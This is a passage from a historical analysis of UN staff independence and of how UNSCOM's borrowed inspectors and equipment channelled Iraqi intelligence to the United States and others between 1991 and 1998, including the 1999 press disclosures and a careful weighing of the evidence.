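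One of the three dissenting judges, the American Stephen Schwebel, thought that the Secretary-General had given the Soviet government's consent more weight than Article 100 allowed. His argument resembles the one that the UN had used against Washington in the 1950s. If dismissing an American on his government's word amounts to taking instructions, it is hard to see why refusing to keep a Russian because his government objects should be different. The majority's best answer is that Yakimetz's contract was for a fixed term and he received everything it promised. That is a fair point about the contract, but it does little to reassure a seconded official who is deciding whether to displease his government.

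The 1990 case of three Chinese translators, Qiu, Zhou and Yao, limited a government's control over UN staff described as seconded. Their fixed-term contracts said they were on secondment from the Chinese government. They wanted to stay, and the UN treated the government's refusal to agree as an obstacle. In Judgment No. 482, the Administrative Tribunal looked beyond the wording of the contracts and found that the conditions for a genuine secondment were missing. It held that the UN should not have let the government's position prevent proper consideration of the translators for further employment.

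In *Higgins*, decided years earlier and cited in *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat*, the tribunal had described a genuine secondment as an arrangement between three parties: the employer that releases the official, the organisation that receives him and the official himself. After 1990 a government could no longer gain a veto over its nationals' careers at the UN simply by having the word "secondment" put in their contracts. If the secondment was genuine, though, the government's consent to an extension still counted, so a state could retain its hold on an official by keeping a real post open for him at home and recording the loan properly.

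## How UNSCOM was staffed and how its data reached intelligence agencies, 1991 to 1998

Hammarskjöld had wanted the UN to limit its use of officials on loan from governments. UNSCOM, which the UN set up in 1991 to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War, depended on them for nearly all its expert work. Its former spokesman recalled in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (Buchanan, 2001) that governments supplied and paid its professional staff. UNSCOM also came to depend on governments for intelligence. Between 1991 and 1998, information from its work reached Washington by at least four routes. UNSCOM's chairman consented to some of these, but one was reportedly used without his knowledge.

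### A commission under the Security Council

Under Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the means of making them. UNSCOM had to check Iraq's declarations, supervise the destruction and then monitor Iraqi industry so that the programmes did not restart. The Council gave the nuclear work to the head of the IAEA, but only UNSCOM's Executive Chairman could choose undeclared sites for inspection. The first chairman was the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, who served until 1997. In an interview for the *Yale-UN Oral History*, Ekeus (1998) said he had planned for about six months' work because he assumed that Iraq would cooperate, since it could export its oil again once it had disarmed.

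UNSCOM was a subsidiary organ of the Council, outside the Secretariat. Formally, the Secretary-General nominated the chairman after consulting the Council, and UNSCOM's reports passed through his office. Ekeus said in a later interview that in practice he reported directly to the Council, because a Secretary-General would have had to weigh political considerations and might have softened the reports (*Yale-UN Oral History*, 2000). Buchanan called the Secretary-General's role a "watching brief".

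In January 1999, as the eavesdropping story broke, Assistant Secretary-General John Ruggie told the *Washington Post* that Secretary-General Kofi Annan "does not exercise direct oversight of UNSCOM" and so did not know of the alleged activities. Gellman (1999), who reported this on 6 January, noted that Annan might want to protect himself from blame. But Ekeus and Buchanan, who had no such reason, describe the reporting line in much the same way.

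This arrangement weakened the independence rule. In the Secretariat, staff answer to the Secretary-General, who is supposed to protect them from governments. In UNSCOM, that task fell almost entirely to a chairman who himself answered to the governments on the Council. Ekeus said that he listened to advice from individual members but told them that only a joint decision could force him to act. This was a sensible defence against instructions, since rival powers would have to agree on them, but it did not stop one member from getting information before the others. In 1991 the American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, would go up to Ekeus's office during breaks in Council meetings and ask for the latest news. When other members wondered why Pickering was so well informed, Ekeus replied that Pickering came on his own initiative and that he himself could not go knocking on everyone else's door.

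The Council also kept UNSCOM out of the regular UN budget, so that the General Assembly could not interfere in its work or its choice of staff. Ekeus thought this helped make UNSCOM independent, but it also meant that UNSCOM had to rely on donors. France provided protective suits and gas masks, Britain computers, the United States laboratory equipment, and Germany helicopters. According to Buchanan, UNSCOM also received roughly $60 million of the frozen Iraqi assets that the United States had transferred to the UN. This money ran out after three or four years, and UNSCOM was then funded mainly by cash from the Gulf states.

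UNSCOM's finances improved after 1996, when it began to receive 0.8 per cent of the proceeds of UN-supervised Iraqi oil sales. The UN had set the share to cover running costs of about $15 million to $16 million every six months. As the Security Council let Iraq sell more oil, UNSCOM took in much more than it spent. By then it could probably have put some of its inspectors on the UN payroll, but it kept borrowing them.

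### Inspectors on loan

UNSCOM paid only its support staff, such as accountants, secretaries and travel clerks, from UN funds. An inspector from the British army kept his army salary and received about $100 a day from the UN for hotels and other local costs. Buchanan had already left the British Foreign Office when UNSCOM asked it to find a spokesman, but the Foreign Office offered him the job and paid him. The Arms Control Association's *Security Council Replaces UNSCOM; Paves Way for Inspections, Sanctions Relief* also describes UNSCOM as relying on arms and intelligence experts whom member states lent and paid, known at the UN as gratis personnel.

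UNSCOM could borrow staff quickly because it could ask a government for, say, a photo interpreter for six months and bypass the UN's recruitment procedures. But few governments had the right people. In another interview from February 1998, in *Yale-UN Oral History*, Ekeus (1998) said that expertise was the absolute priority and geographical spread was secondary. He found chemical weapons specialists fairly easily because he had chaired the negotiations on a treaty to ban the weapons and knew practically all of the specialists. Six or seven countries supplied nearly all the biological weapons specialists, and missile experts came from the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany. Buchanan acknowledged "a bias toward western Anglo-Saxon teams", which he attributed to the small number of governments that had the people and were willing to spare them.

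China at first refused to lend missile experts, and Ekeus thought it was afraid they would reveal secrets. People who worked together every day might keep their national secrets for a month or two, he said, but would then start telling each other how things were done at home. China began to offer experts only after Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, succeeded Ekeus in 1997. States that guard their secrets closely may therefore stay out of a joint inspectorate, leaving it with a staff drawn largely from countries that already share intelligence with one another.

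Many inspectors barely had time to become international officials. For each mission, UNSCOM assembled a team in Bahrain, sent it into Iraq for a week or two and brought it back to Bahrain to write its report. A small core staff in New York did the planning. Senior staff also moved between UNSCOM and their governments. Ekeus's first deputy, the American Robert Gallucci, later took a senior post in the State Department, and Ekeus dealt with him there during later crises with Iraq. Another American, Charles Duelfer, was deputy to both Ekeus and Butler.

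### Immunities and the inspectors' undertaking

In May 1991 the UN and Iraq settled the inspectors' legal status in an exchange of letters (United Nations, 1991, *Juridical Yearbook*). Iraq granted diplomatic immunities to the chairman, his deputy and the other members of the Commission. UN and IAEA officials had their usual functional immunities. Technical experts and other specialists, the category that best fits the borrowed inspectors, were "experts on mission", a status that protects people who carry out a task for the UN without being its officials. General UN rules on gratis personnel also give them this status, and let the donor government withdraw them on a month's notice. A minister told the House of Lords that UNSCOM personnel did not have diplomatic status (UK Parliament, 1997). This was true of the inspectors, but the chairman did have diplomatic immunities.

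The agreement also limited what Iraq could check. UNSCOM could bring in equipment without hindrance, install it for monitoring, and communicate by radio or satellite without restriction, and its premises were inviolable. The inspectors needed these rights because Iraq could otherwise have stopped their work at the airport. But a foreign intelligence service that got its own equipment into an UNSCOM shipment would also benefit from them.

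Article 100's rules for staff do not cover experts on mission, so UNSCOM needed its own agreement with them. Ekeus said in 2000 that every expert had signed a contract to report only to him, take no orders from their government and tell it nothing about the work. Governments that wanted information had to ask him, and he sometimes released an inspection report after deleting sensitive details, such as the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. He conceded that some inspectors may have told their governments about the work, but thought that most had not.

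The undertaking is public because Iraq asked the Secretary-General to circulate it. The version printed in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1998) is narrower than the contract Ekeus described. Inspectors promised to avoid any action that might reflect badly on their status or on the integrity, independence and impartiality it required. They also promised not to give unpublished information to any government or other outsider, or take documents or notes away from the mission. But no clause expressly forbade them to take instructions. Either the earlier contracts had such a clause, or Ekeus was describing the undertaking's purpose more than its wording.

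The only penalty in the text was "immediate repatriation", which meant sending the inspector back to the government that might have received the information. The text was also unclear about what inspectors could disclose after an assignment. The ban on giving information to governments applied "at any time", but the separate list of rules for former inspectors mentioned only publications and the contents of UNSCOM papers, so a former inspector could have argued that he was free to describe what he had seen from memory. According to Gellman (1999), in an article of 2 March, a senior American official told reporters that Americans on UNSCOM teams did not report separately while they were there, but that "afterwards, of course," they were debriefed. The official meant this as a reassurance, but the ban was supposed to prevent such debriefings unless the chairman had approved them.

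Inspectors could pass on information in the course of their duties or with the chairman's prior consent, which he could give for almost anything. The IAEA's regulations have the same two exceptions. When Ekeus later agreed to send recordings of Iraqi radio traffic to foreign intelligence agencies, the inspectors who delivered them therefore did not break their undertaking.

### Why UNSCOM turned to intelligence agencies

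After a few weeks, Ekeus no longer expected Iraq to cooperate. When he visited the chemical weapons complex at al-Muthanna with the first chemical team in 1991, he found the ashes of documents that Iraqi staff had apparently burned just before the inspectors arrived. In June, Iraqi guards refused to let a nuclear team into a fenced compound. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it in hired cars until armed men got out of the Iraqi vehicles and opened fire. The stand-off convinced Ekeus that Iraq was hiding something and that checking its declarations would not be enough. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, drew a similar conclusion from the long series of crises that followed.

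Soon after becoming chairman, Ekeus wrote to many governments and asked for everything they knew about Iraq's weapons. At first only the United States replied. Others followed once UNSCOM had shown that it could keep information secret. Governments often presented their information so as to steer the inspectors in a particular direction. UNSCOM set up a unit to compare it with the inspectors' own findings and with photographs from an American U-2 reconnaissance plane. The pilot was American but formally under UNSCOM's command. According to Buchanan, UNSCOM avoided the word "intelligence" and spoke of "information", which it was entitled to collect. By 1998 Ekeus believed that UNSCOM knew more about Iraq's programmes than any single intelligence agency did.

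UNSCOM took secrecy seriously, mainly to protect itself from Iraq. Ekeus worried that someone was warning the Iraqis about coming inspections, so only he, the mission planner and the operations officer knew the targets in advance. The teams learned them only after arriving in Iraq. UNSCOM also built rooms in its Baghdad centre where Iraqi microphones could not pick up conversations. These precautions would have done little to stop an American member of the inner circle from informing Washington.

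UNSCOM's need for intelligence grew in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected. His defection showed UNSCOM that Iraq had an organised system for hiding weapons and documents. Buchanan recalled that the people who ran it came largely from the security and intelligence services and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected Saddam Hussein. An American official whom Gellman quoted in January 1999 said the systems for hiding weapons and protecting Saddam were "one and the same". Both used the same encrypted radio frequencies.

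The affair is hard to judge because an agency could collect exactly what UNSCOM needed and still use it to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors could learn from a recording how Iraq moved documents between buildings, and a hostile government could learn from the same recording who guarded the president and how the guards communicated. Ekeus said that he had warned members of the Security Council early in 1997 that tracking the weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein. The members therefore had some notice of the problem, although a general warning would not have identified the agencies that were listening.

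There may also have been less to find than the inspectors thought. Braut-Hegghammer (2004) notes in *Disarming Iraq?* that UNSCOM left in 1998 unable to confirm that Iraq had fully disarmed, but that the American-led search after the 2003 invasion found no large stores of chemical or biological weapons. UNSCOM could not have known this in 1996, when Iraqi officials were still blocking its teams and moving material.

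### The four routes to Washington

Most of the evidence comes from three *Washington Post* articles of early 1999, two by Gellman (6 January and 2 March) and one by Thomas Lippman and Gellman (8 January). Klevnas reposted the 8 January article to a mailing list on Iraqi sanctions, in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Many of the articles' sources were anonymous American and UN officials.

| Route | Who employed the people | Who owned the equipment | Who could read the data | Who could have noticed | Basis |
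|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by US team leaders, 1991 | Not stated; probably the US government | Not stated | Washington | Ekeus, who stopped it | Ekeus by name, in Gellman |
| Portable scanners, 1996–97 | Governments that lent inspectors | Not stated; an inspector had asked Israel to supply it | Agencies in Britain, Israel and the United States | Ekeus and the inspectors involved | Ekeus's memo, in Gellman, and his 2000 interview; otherwise mostly unnamed officials, in Lippman and Gellman |
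| Automated monitors, from March 1998 | The US government ran the operation | The United States | The US National Security Agency (NSA); Butler and Duelfer saw what it passed on | Butler and Duelfer, but neither could tell what the NSA held back | Mostly unnamed officials, in Lippman and Gellman |
| Hidden antennas in camera relays, from about 1996 | US military intelligence and the CIA | UNSCOM's relay stations, with American antennas inside | US intelligence agencies | UNSCOM and Iraqi technicians; the CIA reportedly told Duelfer | Unnamed officials and classified documents, in Gellman |

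### Direct reports in 1991

The 1991 episode is the simplest of the four and the least documented. Ekeus told Gellman that during an early and contentious inspection, the American team leaders had sent their findings straight to Washington. He said he had objected forcefully and ended the practice. He was defending his record, so he had reason to stress how firmly he had responded, but he is unlikely to have invented a breach under his own leadership.

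Team leaders were supposed to report to New York. When the Iraqis blocked the nuclear team in June 1991, its leader telephoned Ekeus, who ordered the inspectors to withdraw. A leader could also call Washington without hidden equipment, because UNSCOM was free to communicate by satellite. There is no record of how Ekeus found out about direct reporting to Washington, but he could discover and forbid it because the team leaders worked for him and he knew who was supposed to receive their reports.

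### Scanners and borrowed code-breakers

In 1996 Ekeus himself authorised the collection of Iraqi radio traffic, in what he called "special collection missions". The idea came from Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer working as an UNSCOM inspector. On a trip to Israel in 1995, according to Lippman and Gellman, Ritter proposed that Israeli intelligence supply commercial scanners and recorders for inspectors to carry in Iraq. On these missions, inspectors mapped the frequencies that the Iraqi security services used and recorded their encrypted conversations.

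The recordings were most valuable during inspections. As a team approached a site, Iraqi officials used low-powered VHF radios to warn the people there and tell them to hide things. These weak signals are hard to pick up from a distance, so an inspector nearby could record traffic that a government might otherwise miss. The missions were part of an operation code-named Shake the Tree, in which UNSCOM timed its inspections so that intelligence agencies could watch and listen as Iraq moved forbidden material.

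UNSCOM could record the signals but not decode them. Inspectors carried the recordings out by hand, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States deciphered and translated them. This took too long to help a team standing outside a locked building, but the transcripts later showed how the concealment system worked.

Ekeus defended the eavesdropping in 2000. He read Resolution 687 as allowing UNSCOM to use sensors, and Iraq was constantly spying on the inspectors, so he decided to counter this by listening to the Iraqis' conversations. He stressed that the effort was multinational and that a country other than the United States led it. His legal argument has some force for conversations about hiding weapons. Having several countries involved also made it harder for one of them to treat the operation as its own.

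It did not give UNSCOM control of the results, however. In September 1996 Ekeus gave the director of the CIA, John Deutch, a memo about the three missions that UNSCOM had carried out since January. He wrote that the commission had been "denied access to the data collected by these missions". This is probably the best evidence about the scanner missions, because Gellman quotes a document that the chairman wrote while they were under way. UNSCOM's inspectors had collected the recordings at some risk to themselves, but UNSCOM could not obtain the results from the agencies that had received them. Ekeus had authorised the missions, but he could do little except complain or stop them.

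### The American takeover in March 1998

By early 1998 UNSCOM had decided that carrying scanners was too dangerous. In March the United States took over and replaced the scanners with automated monitors, which officials called black boxes. Lippman and Gellman report that UN inspectors had secretly installed equipment in Iraq, but they do not say who placed each box. The monitors followed only the frequencies that interested the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. The boxes relayed their intercepts to a satellite link in a neighbouring country, which sent them to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, for decoding and translation.

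People involved disagreed about why the United States had taken over. Ritter accused Washington of pressing Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control all the intelligence. American officials said Ekeus and Butler had feared for the inspectors' lives if the Iraqis found the scanners. Both explanations could be true, since using equipment that no one had to carry was safer for the inspectors and also removed the other countries from the operation.

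The United States ruled that only Butler and Duelfer could see the intercepted material. It shut out Ritter, who had come up with the idea. Officials cited his marriage to a Russian and a Justice Department investigation into whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. Ritter resigned in August 1998 and complained publicly that the United States had cut off the flow of intelligence to UNSCOM, but American officials replied that they had cut off only him.

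The material UNSCOM received also became less complete. Israel's code-breaking organisation, Unit 8200, had provided complete transcripts, but the NSA sent only "tear line" versions, the portions of an intelligence report that an agency considers safe to share with outsiders. While more than one country was decoding recordings, UNSCOM could in principle have given the same recording to two of them and compared the transcripts, but it lost that option after March 1998.

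American officials admitted that Washington kept some information for itself, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam Hussein, but insisted that UNSCOM received everything relevant to its work. Some UNSCOM officials doubted this so strongly that the United States arranged for them to visit Fort Meade and inspect the raw material. This was a real concession from a very secretive agency, but the visitors could examine only what their hosts showed them. They had no independent record of what the monitors had collected, so UNSCOM could not check the results of an operation for which it was now providing cover.

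### Antennas in the camera network

UNSCOM's chairmen knew about the scanners and the automated monitors, but reportedly not about the hidden antennas. According to Gellman, the opportunity to install the antennas came when UNSCOM changed the video system it used to watch distant Iraqi sites. From 1993 the cameras recorded onto tape, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through relay stations that boosted the signal. The network eventually covered more than 300 sites and let inspectors watch them almost in real time.

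The United States had lent UNSCOM the technicians who installed and maintained this system. Gellman's sources said the technicians were intelligence operatives who had built antennas into the relay stations to intercept microwave transmissions. Iraqi commanders used microwave links to communicate with their infantry and armoured forces. These links send a narrow beam from one hilltop to another. Aircraft and satellites have difficulty intercepting the beam, but a relay station near its path was well placed to do so. The technicians placed some of the stations close to important junctions in the Iraqi military network.

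The principal designer was a military intelligence engineer. He and his team travelled to Iraq repeatedly between September 1995 and June 1996 for what they called maintenance. At least two other technicians who ran the cameras worked for the CIA's clandestine service. Unlike the scanner traffic, the microwave intercepts were of little use to the commission. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotation policy of an Iraqi army corps.

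The United States already had access to the scanner recordings, but officials wanted a source that did not depend on UNSCOM's cooperation. "We were very concerned about protecting our independence of access," one of them said. They decided not to tell Ekeus or Butler. They had considered that discovery might damage international arms control, but judged that the stakes in Iraq were high enough and the chance of being caught low enough to justify the risk.

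According to unnamed sources in Washington, the CIA did inform Duelfer, so that he could help prevent UNSCOM's headquarters from interfering. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. If the account is correct, UNSCOM's deputy chairman was keeping an American operation secret from its chairman.

Colonel James Moore, UNSCOM's director of operations, came closer to discovering it. The engineer told UNSCOM so little about his work that the two men clashed repeatedly, and Washington eventually recalled Moore, a US Air Force officer. Gellman does not say that the clashes led to the recall. But Moore was asking questions about an American team while the American government employed him and could end his time at UNSCOM.

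Others noticed signs of the operation. UNSCOM technicians detected short bursts of radio transmission from the ground when American U-2 planes passed overhead, but could not identify their source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and suggested to Tehran that Americans were running an interception operation from the UN headquarters in Baghdad. British intelligence intercepted his message and asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997. The NSA gave none, so British agencies had to guess what the Americans were doing, even though Britain was the closest intelligence ally of the United States and was helping to decode the scanner recordings.

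Ekeus did not believe the story about the antennas. He told Gellman that Iraqi technicians dismantled the relay stations "all the time" and would have recognised anything that did not belong there. In 2000 he was less certain. He said that he did not know whether there had been an undercover operation in UNSCOM, and that any such operation would have been "stupid beyond belief". He associated the reports mainly with Butler's time as chairman, although the maintenance trips that Gellman describes took place while Ekeus was chairman.

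Ekeus's objection is weaker because a relay station has antennas anyway, and a skilled engineer could have designed extra ones to look like part of it. Telling them apart would have required someone who knew what the station needed to carry video signals and was willing to report anything more. UNSCOM had left that judgement to the technicians who built the stations, whom the United States had chosen.

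## The reports of 1999: what was alleged, admitted and shown

The public learned about the eavesdropping in stages between October 1998 and March 1999. The operations that UNSCOM's chairmen had approved came out first, and the hidden antennas last. American officials changed their account during that time, so both the date and the wording of a denial matter.

### Five months of disclosure

The *Washington Post* published its first account on 11 and 12 October 1998, about six weeks after Ritter resigned. *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons* (Mylroie, 1998), a newsletter by a critic of President Clinton's Iraq policy, summarises the articles. Much of the account concerned American efforts to slow UNSCOM down. In January 1998, for instance, the United States had asked Butler to pull Ritter out of Baghdad and abandon a search of the Special Security Organization, which hid the weapons.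 The newspaper also described Shake the Tree and quoted briefly from Ekeus's complaint to the CIA. But it left out operational details at the government's request and did not yet openly discuss the evidence that UNSCOM's own inspectors had been collecting signals.

That evidence appeared in two newspapers on 6 January 1999. Gellman reported in the *Post* that Annan had obtained what he regarded as convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Lynch (1999) described the same operation in the *Boston Globe* article *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, citing American and UN sources. A White House spokesman would not comment on intelligence matters, but other officials privately told Lynch that the operation existed.

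Butler replied the same day that UNSCOM had "never conducted spying for anybody". James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said that, as he understood it, the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime. Lippman and Goshko (1999) pointed out in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that Rubin's wording did not rule out an operation that looked for weapons and also produced information useful against the regime.

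By the next day officials were confirming such an operation. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, noted that until then the government had denied using intelligence connected with UNSCOM for its own purposes. Officials now disclosed many details they had asked the *Post* to withhold in October, hoping to show that the eavesdropping had served UNSCOM's search for weapons. The *New York Times* of 7 January, as later quoted by the media-watch group FAIR, reported that American officials said American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams.

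Vest and Madsen (1999) found almost no consistency in the press reports about which agencies had taken part or what techniques they had used. According to them, the *New York Times* reported that one CIA officer went to Baghdad in March 1998 to set up an automated device, while *TIME* said it was several people from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service. *TIME* also reported that the devices left Iraq in the UN's baggage in December, but Lynch's sources believed the operation was still running in January. These contradictions do not affect the main admission, but they are a reason not to rely on any single detail.

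On 23 February the *New York Times* reported on the proofs of a book by Ritter. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, Ritter claimed that CIA paramilitary officers had served on UNSCOM teams, and that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it. James Foley, Rubin's deputy, said that day that charges of American espionage inside UNSCOM were "unfathomable" except as material for Saddam Hussein's propaganda. The UN's *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1999) records only that the deputy spokesman had no comment and suggested asking UNSCOM.

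A week later, on 2 March, Gellman reported the hidden antennas. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, wrote that, unlike the operation Washington had admitted, this one was unknown to UNSCOM and had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. Spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat any categorical denial. A White House spokesman told reporters that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had kept information from UNSCOM.

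### Annan's advisers and Richard Butler

Gellman's sources for the January article included people he called confidants of Annan. Some of Annan's advisers acknowledged that Annan was spreading his concerns partly to push Butler to resign. Butler was unacceptable to Iraq and unpopular with Russia and China. According to Lippman and Goshko, Annan's team believed that the Security Council would never lift sanctions while Butler ran the inspections. Annan could not say so openly without breaking with the American government, which had helped make him Secretary-General.

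Some members of the Secretariat had urged the Secretary-General to take the matter up directly with Washington. Only the UN could object to such interference, but he refused to risk a dispute with its most powerful member. He apparently left the objection to the press, and one adviser said he would rather see newspapers report the story.

Annan's spokesman said publicly that Annan had "only rumours", had asked Butler about them and had received a categorical denial (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999). He also said that Annan was not trying to make Butler resign. In *US Spying Goals in Iraq Called Difficult* (Lynch, 1999), an anonymous American official said that Madeleine Albright, the Secretary of State, had telephoned Annan that morning and "read him the riot act" before he issued the statement. Rubin,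 however, said that Annan had called Albright to declare his support for Butler. Annan's spokesman agreed with the anonymous official that Albright had made the call, but not about its tone.

The next day the spokesman conceded that the latest newspaper reports gave the allegations more credence, according to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1999) for 7 January. But he said the UN was "not Scotland Yard" and had no professional means of investigating its members' intelligence services. It would wait to see what others could corroborate, he added, and meanwhile Annan had to take Butler's denial at face value.

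The American government blamed Annan's office for the leak, which the *Post*'s own editorial page called a "gutless ploy". American officials confirmed much of the story within two days, but the motive behind the leak was real and probably affected the emphasis. People who wanted Butler gone had reason to present UNSCOM as a willing partner, and one of Annan's advisers accused it of having "directly facilitated" an American intelligence system. The March article relied on American government employees and documents, and in their account the United States had deceived UNSCOM's leaders.

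### The American defences

Officials described the surplus intelligence as a windfall, a bonus or a byproduct. They argued that they could not help hearing about both the weapons and Saddam Hussein's security, because the same units handled both. A senior intelligence official asked *TIME* whether his colleagues were "supposed to put our fingers in our ears". This is a fair defence of what was overheard on the scanner missions, and both of UNSCOM's chairmen accepted that the two subjects overlapped.

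It is a weaker defence of keeping what they overheard. Ritter told Lynch that when his team came across information about Saddam Hussein's personal safety, "we would dump it". He may have been flattering his own conduct, but an inspectorate could certainly adopt such a rule. Washington kept the extra information it collected. Some officials told Lynch privately that the United States had used it to track Saddam Hussein's movements. Others told Lippman and Gellman that it had been of little value, but that does not settle whether the government was entitled to it. In March the White House spokesman said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used to change the regime.

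The windfall argument does not apply to the antennas. An American official with direct knowledge of the intercepts told Gellman that the intercepted messages were normal military communications, unrelated to UNSCOM except as pieces of a larger intelligence picture.

American officials also insisted in January that no Americans on the teams reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels. Ekeus's account of the team leaders in 1991 contradicts this for the early period. For later years the claim holds only if debriefings at home do not count as reports, because a senior official admitted the debriefings that same week. If the March article is right, the claim was false even on that reading, because the government had sent technicians to create a channel that UNSCOM could not see. Intelligence agencies often refuse to confirm or deny anything, so their silence in March would normally prove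 little, but it is more telling here because the State Department had ridiculed the charge seven days earlier.

Rubin offered a different defence in March, without confirming that there had been any espionage. He called Iraq "a unique case in history", arguing that it need not set a precedent because the Security Council had imposed UNSCOM on Iraq, whereas other states accept arms inspections voluntarily. He was right about the legal difference, but other states would not necessarily ignore what happened. Under any treaty or resolution, a government deciding whether to admit inspectors will want to know whether their equipment does only what they say it does. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all said that the charges could make it harder to verify other agreements, a risk that the officials who decided on the antennas had foreseen. Compulsion arguably makes the rule more important, because a state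 that cannot refuse inspectors has no other protection against their misuse.

### What the participants said later

Ekeus had rejected the antenna story in March 1999, but on Swedish radio on 28 July 2002 he said that the Americans had placed two people in UNSCOM as experts, though he did not know which service they came from. He said that they had also tried to plant listening devices and had set up a centre at UNSCOM's headquarters to analyse information. He did not believe that they had achieved their aim in practice. The English text of his remarks comes from a translated newspaper report of the interview, which Iraq's ambassador to the UN circulated (Aldouri, 2002, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*).

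Iraq's foreign minister left out that last doubt when he summarised the interview in a covering letter. With the doubt included, the interview is compatible with what Ekeus said in 1999, because a government can place agents in an organisation even if their equipment doesn't work. Still, in 1999 Ekeus could hardly believe that anything serious had happened, and three years later he named the United States and said how many agents there were. The interview reached the UN in a translation supplied by an interested government, so its exact wording is weak evidence.

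The former inspector Åke Sellström, another Swede, told Swedish television in 2002 that some of his colleagues had probably spied for their governments. The NZ Herald reported that he suspected this because one team member had made too many copies of documents and others had visited their embassies at night, which the rules did not really allow. He also said that intercepted Iraqi communications had reached the American and Israeli militaries, and that the United States and its allies bombed some sites about a week after inspectors had visited them. Sellström spoke under his own name and had no obvious stake in the dispute, but he was inferring spying from odd behaviour, and a person may have innocent reasons for going to an embassy.

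Ritter is a difficult witness. He first accused the United States of giving UNSCOM too little support, and later of infiltrating it. In *Richard Butler*, a 1999 interview for a FRONTLINE television documentary, Butler said that Ritter had offered four or five explanations that contradicted one another. As an example, Butler cited a charge of political interference in Ritter's book. The charge rested partly on a meeting between Butler and Albright in Bahrain, which Butler said had never taken place. According to CBS, the *New York Times* had also noted that Ritter did not provide proof for all his claims. But two days after Lynch published Ritter's account of the American takeover of the eavesdropping in 1998, officials confirmed its essentials.

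The same confirmation is awkward for Butler. Ritter had said that Butler approved the takeover. Butler told Lynch it was "completely false" that he had handed such a function to the Americans "to operate within our organization". Yet American officials said that he and Duelfer received the transcripts, so he must at least have known who was running the system. He may have meant that the operation was never part of UNSCOM, in which case his denial would be accurate but would leave open whether he had approved it.

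Butler was more candid with FRONTLINE. He said he had approved gifts of people and technology to break through Iraqi deception, but had turned down some ideas because they might have come close to a line that UNSCOM should not cross. He also said he could not know whether others had been "piggy-backing" on UNSCOM without telling it, but that it would have been wrong if they had. According to close associates, he had said in private that if the antenna story was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers".

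Duelfer defended the use of borrowed staff. He told Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, that when UNSCOM asked a country for three linguists, it did not ask which part of the government they came from, because it cared only about good translation. "The Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts," he added. Crossette reported that UNSCOM had no means of checking the experts it borrowed. Duelfer was right about where weapons expertise is found, but the practice he described could also let a covert technician join without anyone questioning him.

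Russia and France may have used the same opportunity. Other staff members told Crossette that the "political advisers" the two governments had added in 1998 were there to monitor and influence the work. Commission officials also said that Russians had apparently warned Iraq of early inspections until UNSCOM found the leaks. These are accusations by colleagues, but they make it unlikely that Americans were the only staff with a second loyalty.

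| Claim | Standing | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors recorded Iraqi radio traffic, and foreign agencies decoded it | Admitted | American officials in January 1999; Ekeus |
| The United States took over in 1998 and kept part of the material | Admitted | American officials, in Lippman and Gellman |
| The United States debriefed inspectors when they came home | Admitted | A senior American official; Butler thought all governments did it |
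| American intelligence officers served on UNSCOM teams | Supported by several sources | TIME, the *New York Times*, Gellman, Ritter and, in 2002, Ekeus |
| American technicians hid antennas in the camera network without UNSCOM's knowledge | Rests on unnamed officials and unpublished documents | Gellman; Ekeus doubted it |
| The CIA told Duelfer about the antennas | Rests on unnamed officials | Gellman |
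| UNSCOM received everything relevant to its work | Disputed | American officials asserted it; some UNSCOM officials doubted it |
| CIA officers on an UNSCOM team helped to organise the 1996 coup attempt | Disputed | Ritter, without published proof |

The antenna story is probably true in outline, and the evidence for it is stronger than its place in the table might suggest. Gellman drew on both officials and classified documents and gave specific details of dates and equipment, and the government did not issue a denial that it had recently been eager to give. But nobody has produced one of the antennas, and the only former chairman who discussed the engineering thought it implausible.

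### Which rules the affair broke

Article 100 of the Charter did not strictly cover UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors, who were experts on mission. But their own undertaking required similar independence, so the article is still a useful standard.

An inspector does not break the rule against instructions if his government questions him after he returns home, because his UN duties are over and a question about past work is not an order about how to do it. He would break it if the government had told him beforehand what to look for. The promise of secrecy was stricter, because it banned informing governments "at any time". Butler, however, told FRONTLINE that the promise applied while people were working for UNSCOM, and said "of course they would" brief their governments afterwards. An inspector could reasonably claim that his chief tolerated such briefings, even if the written promise banned them.

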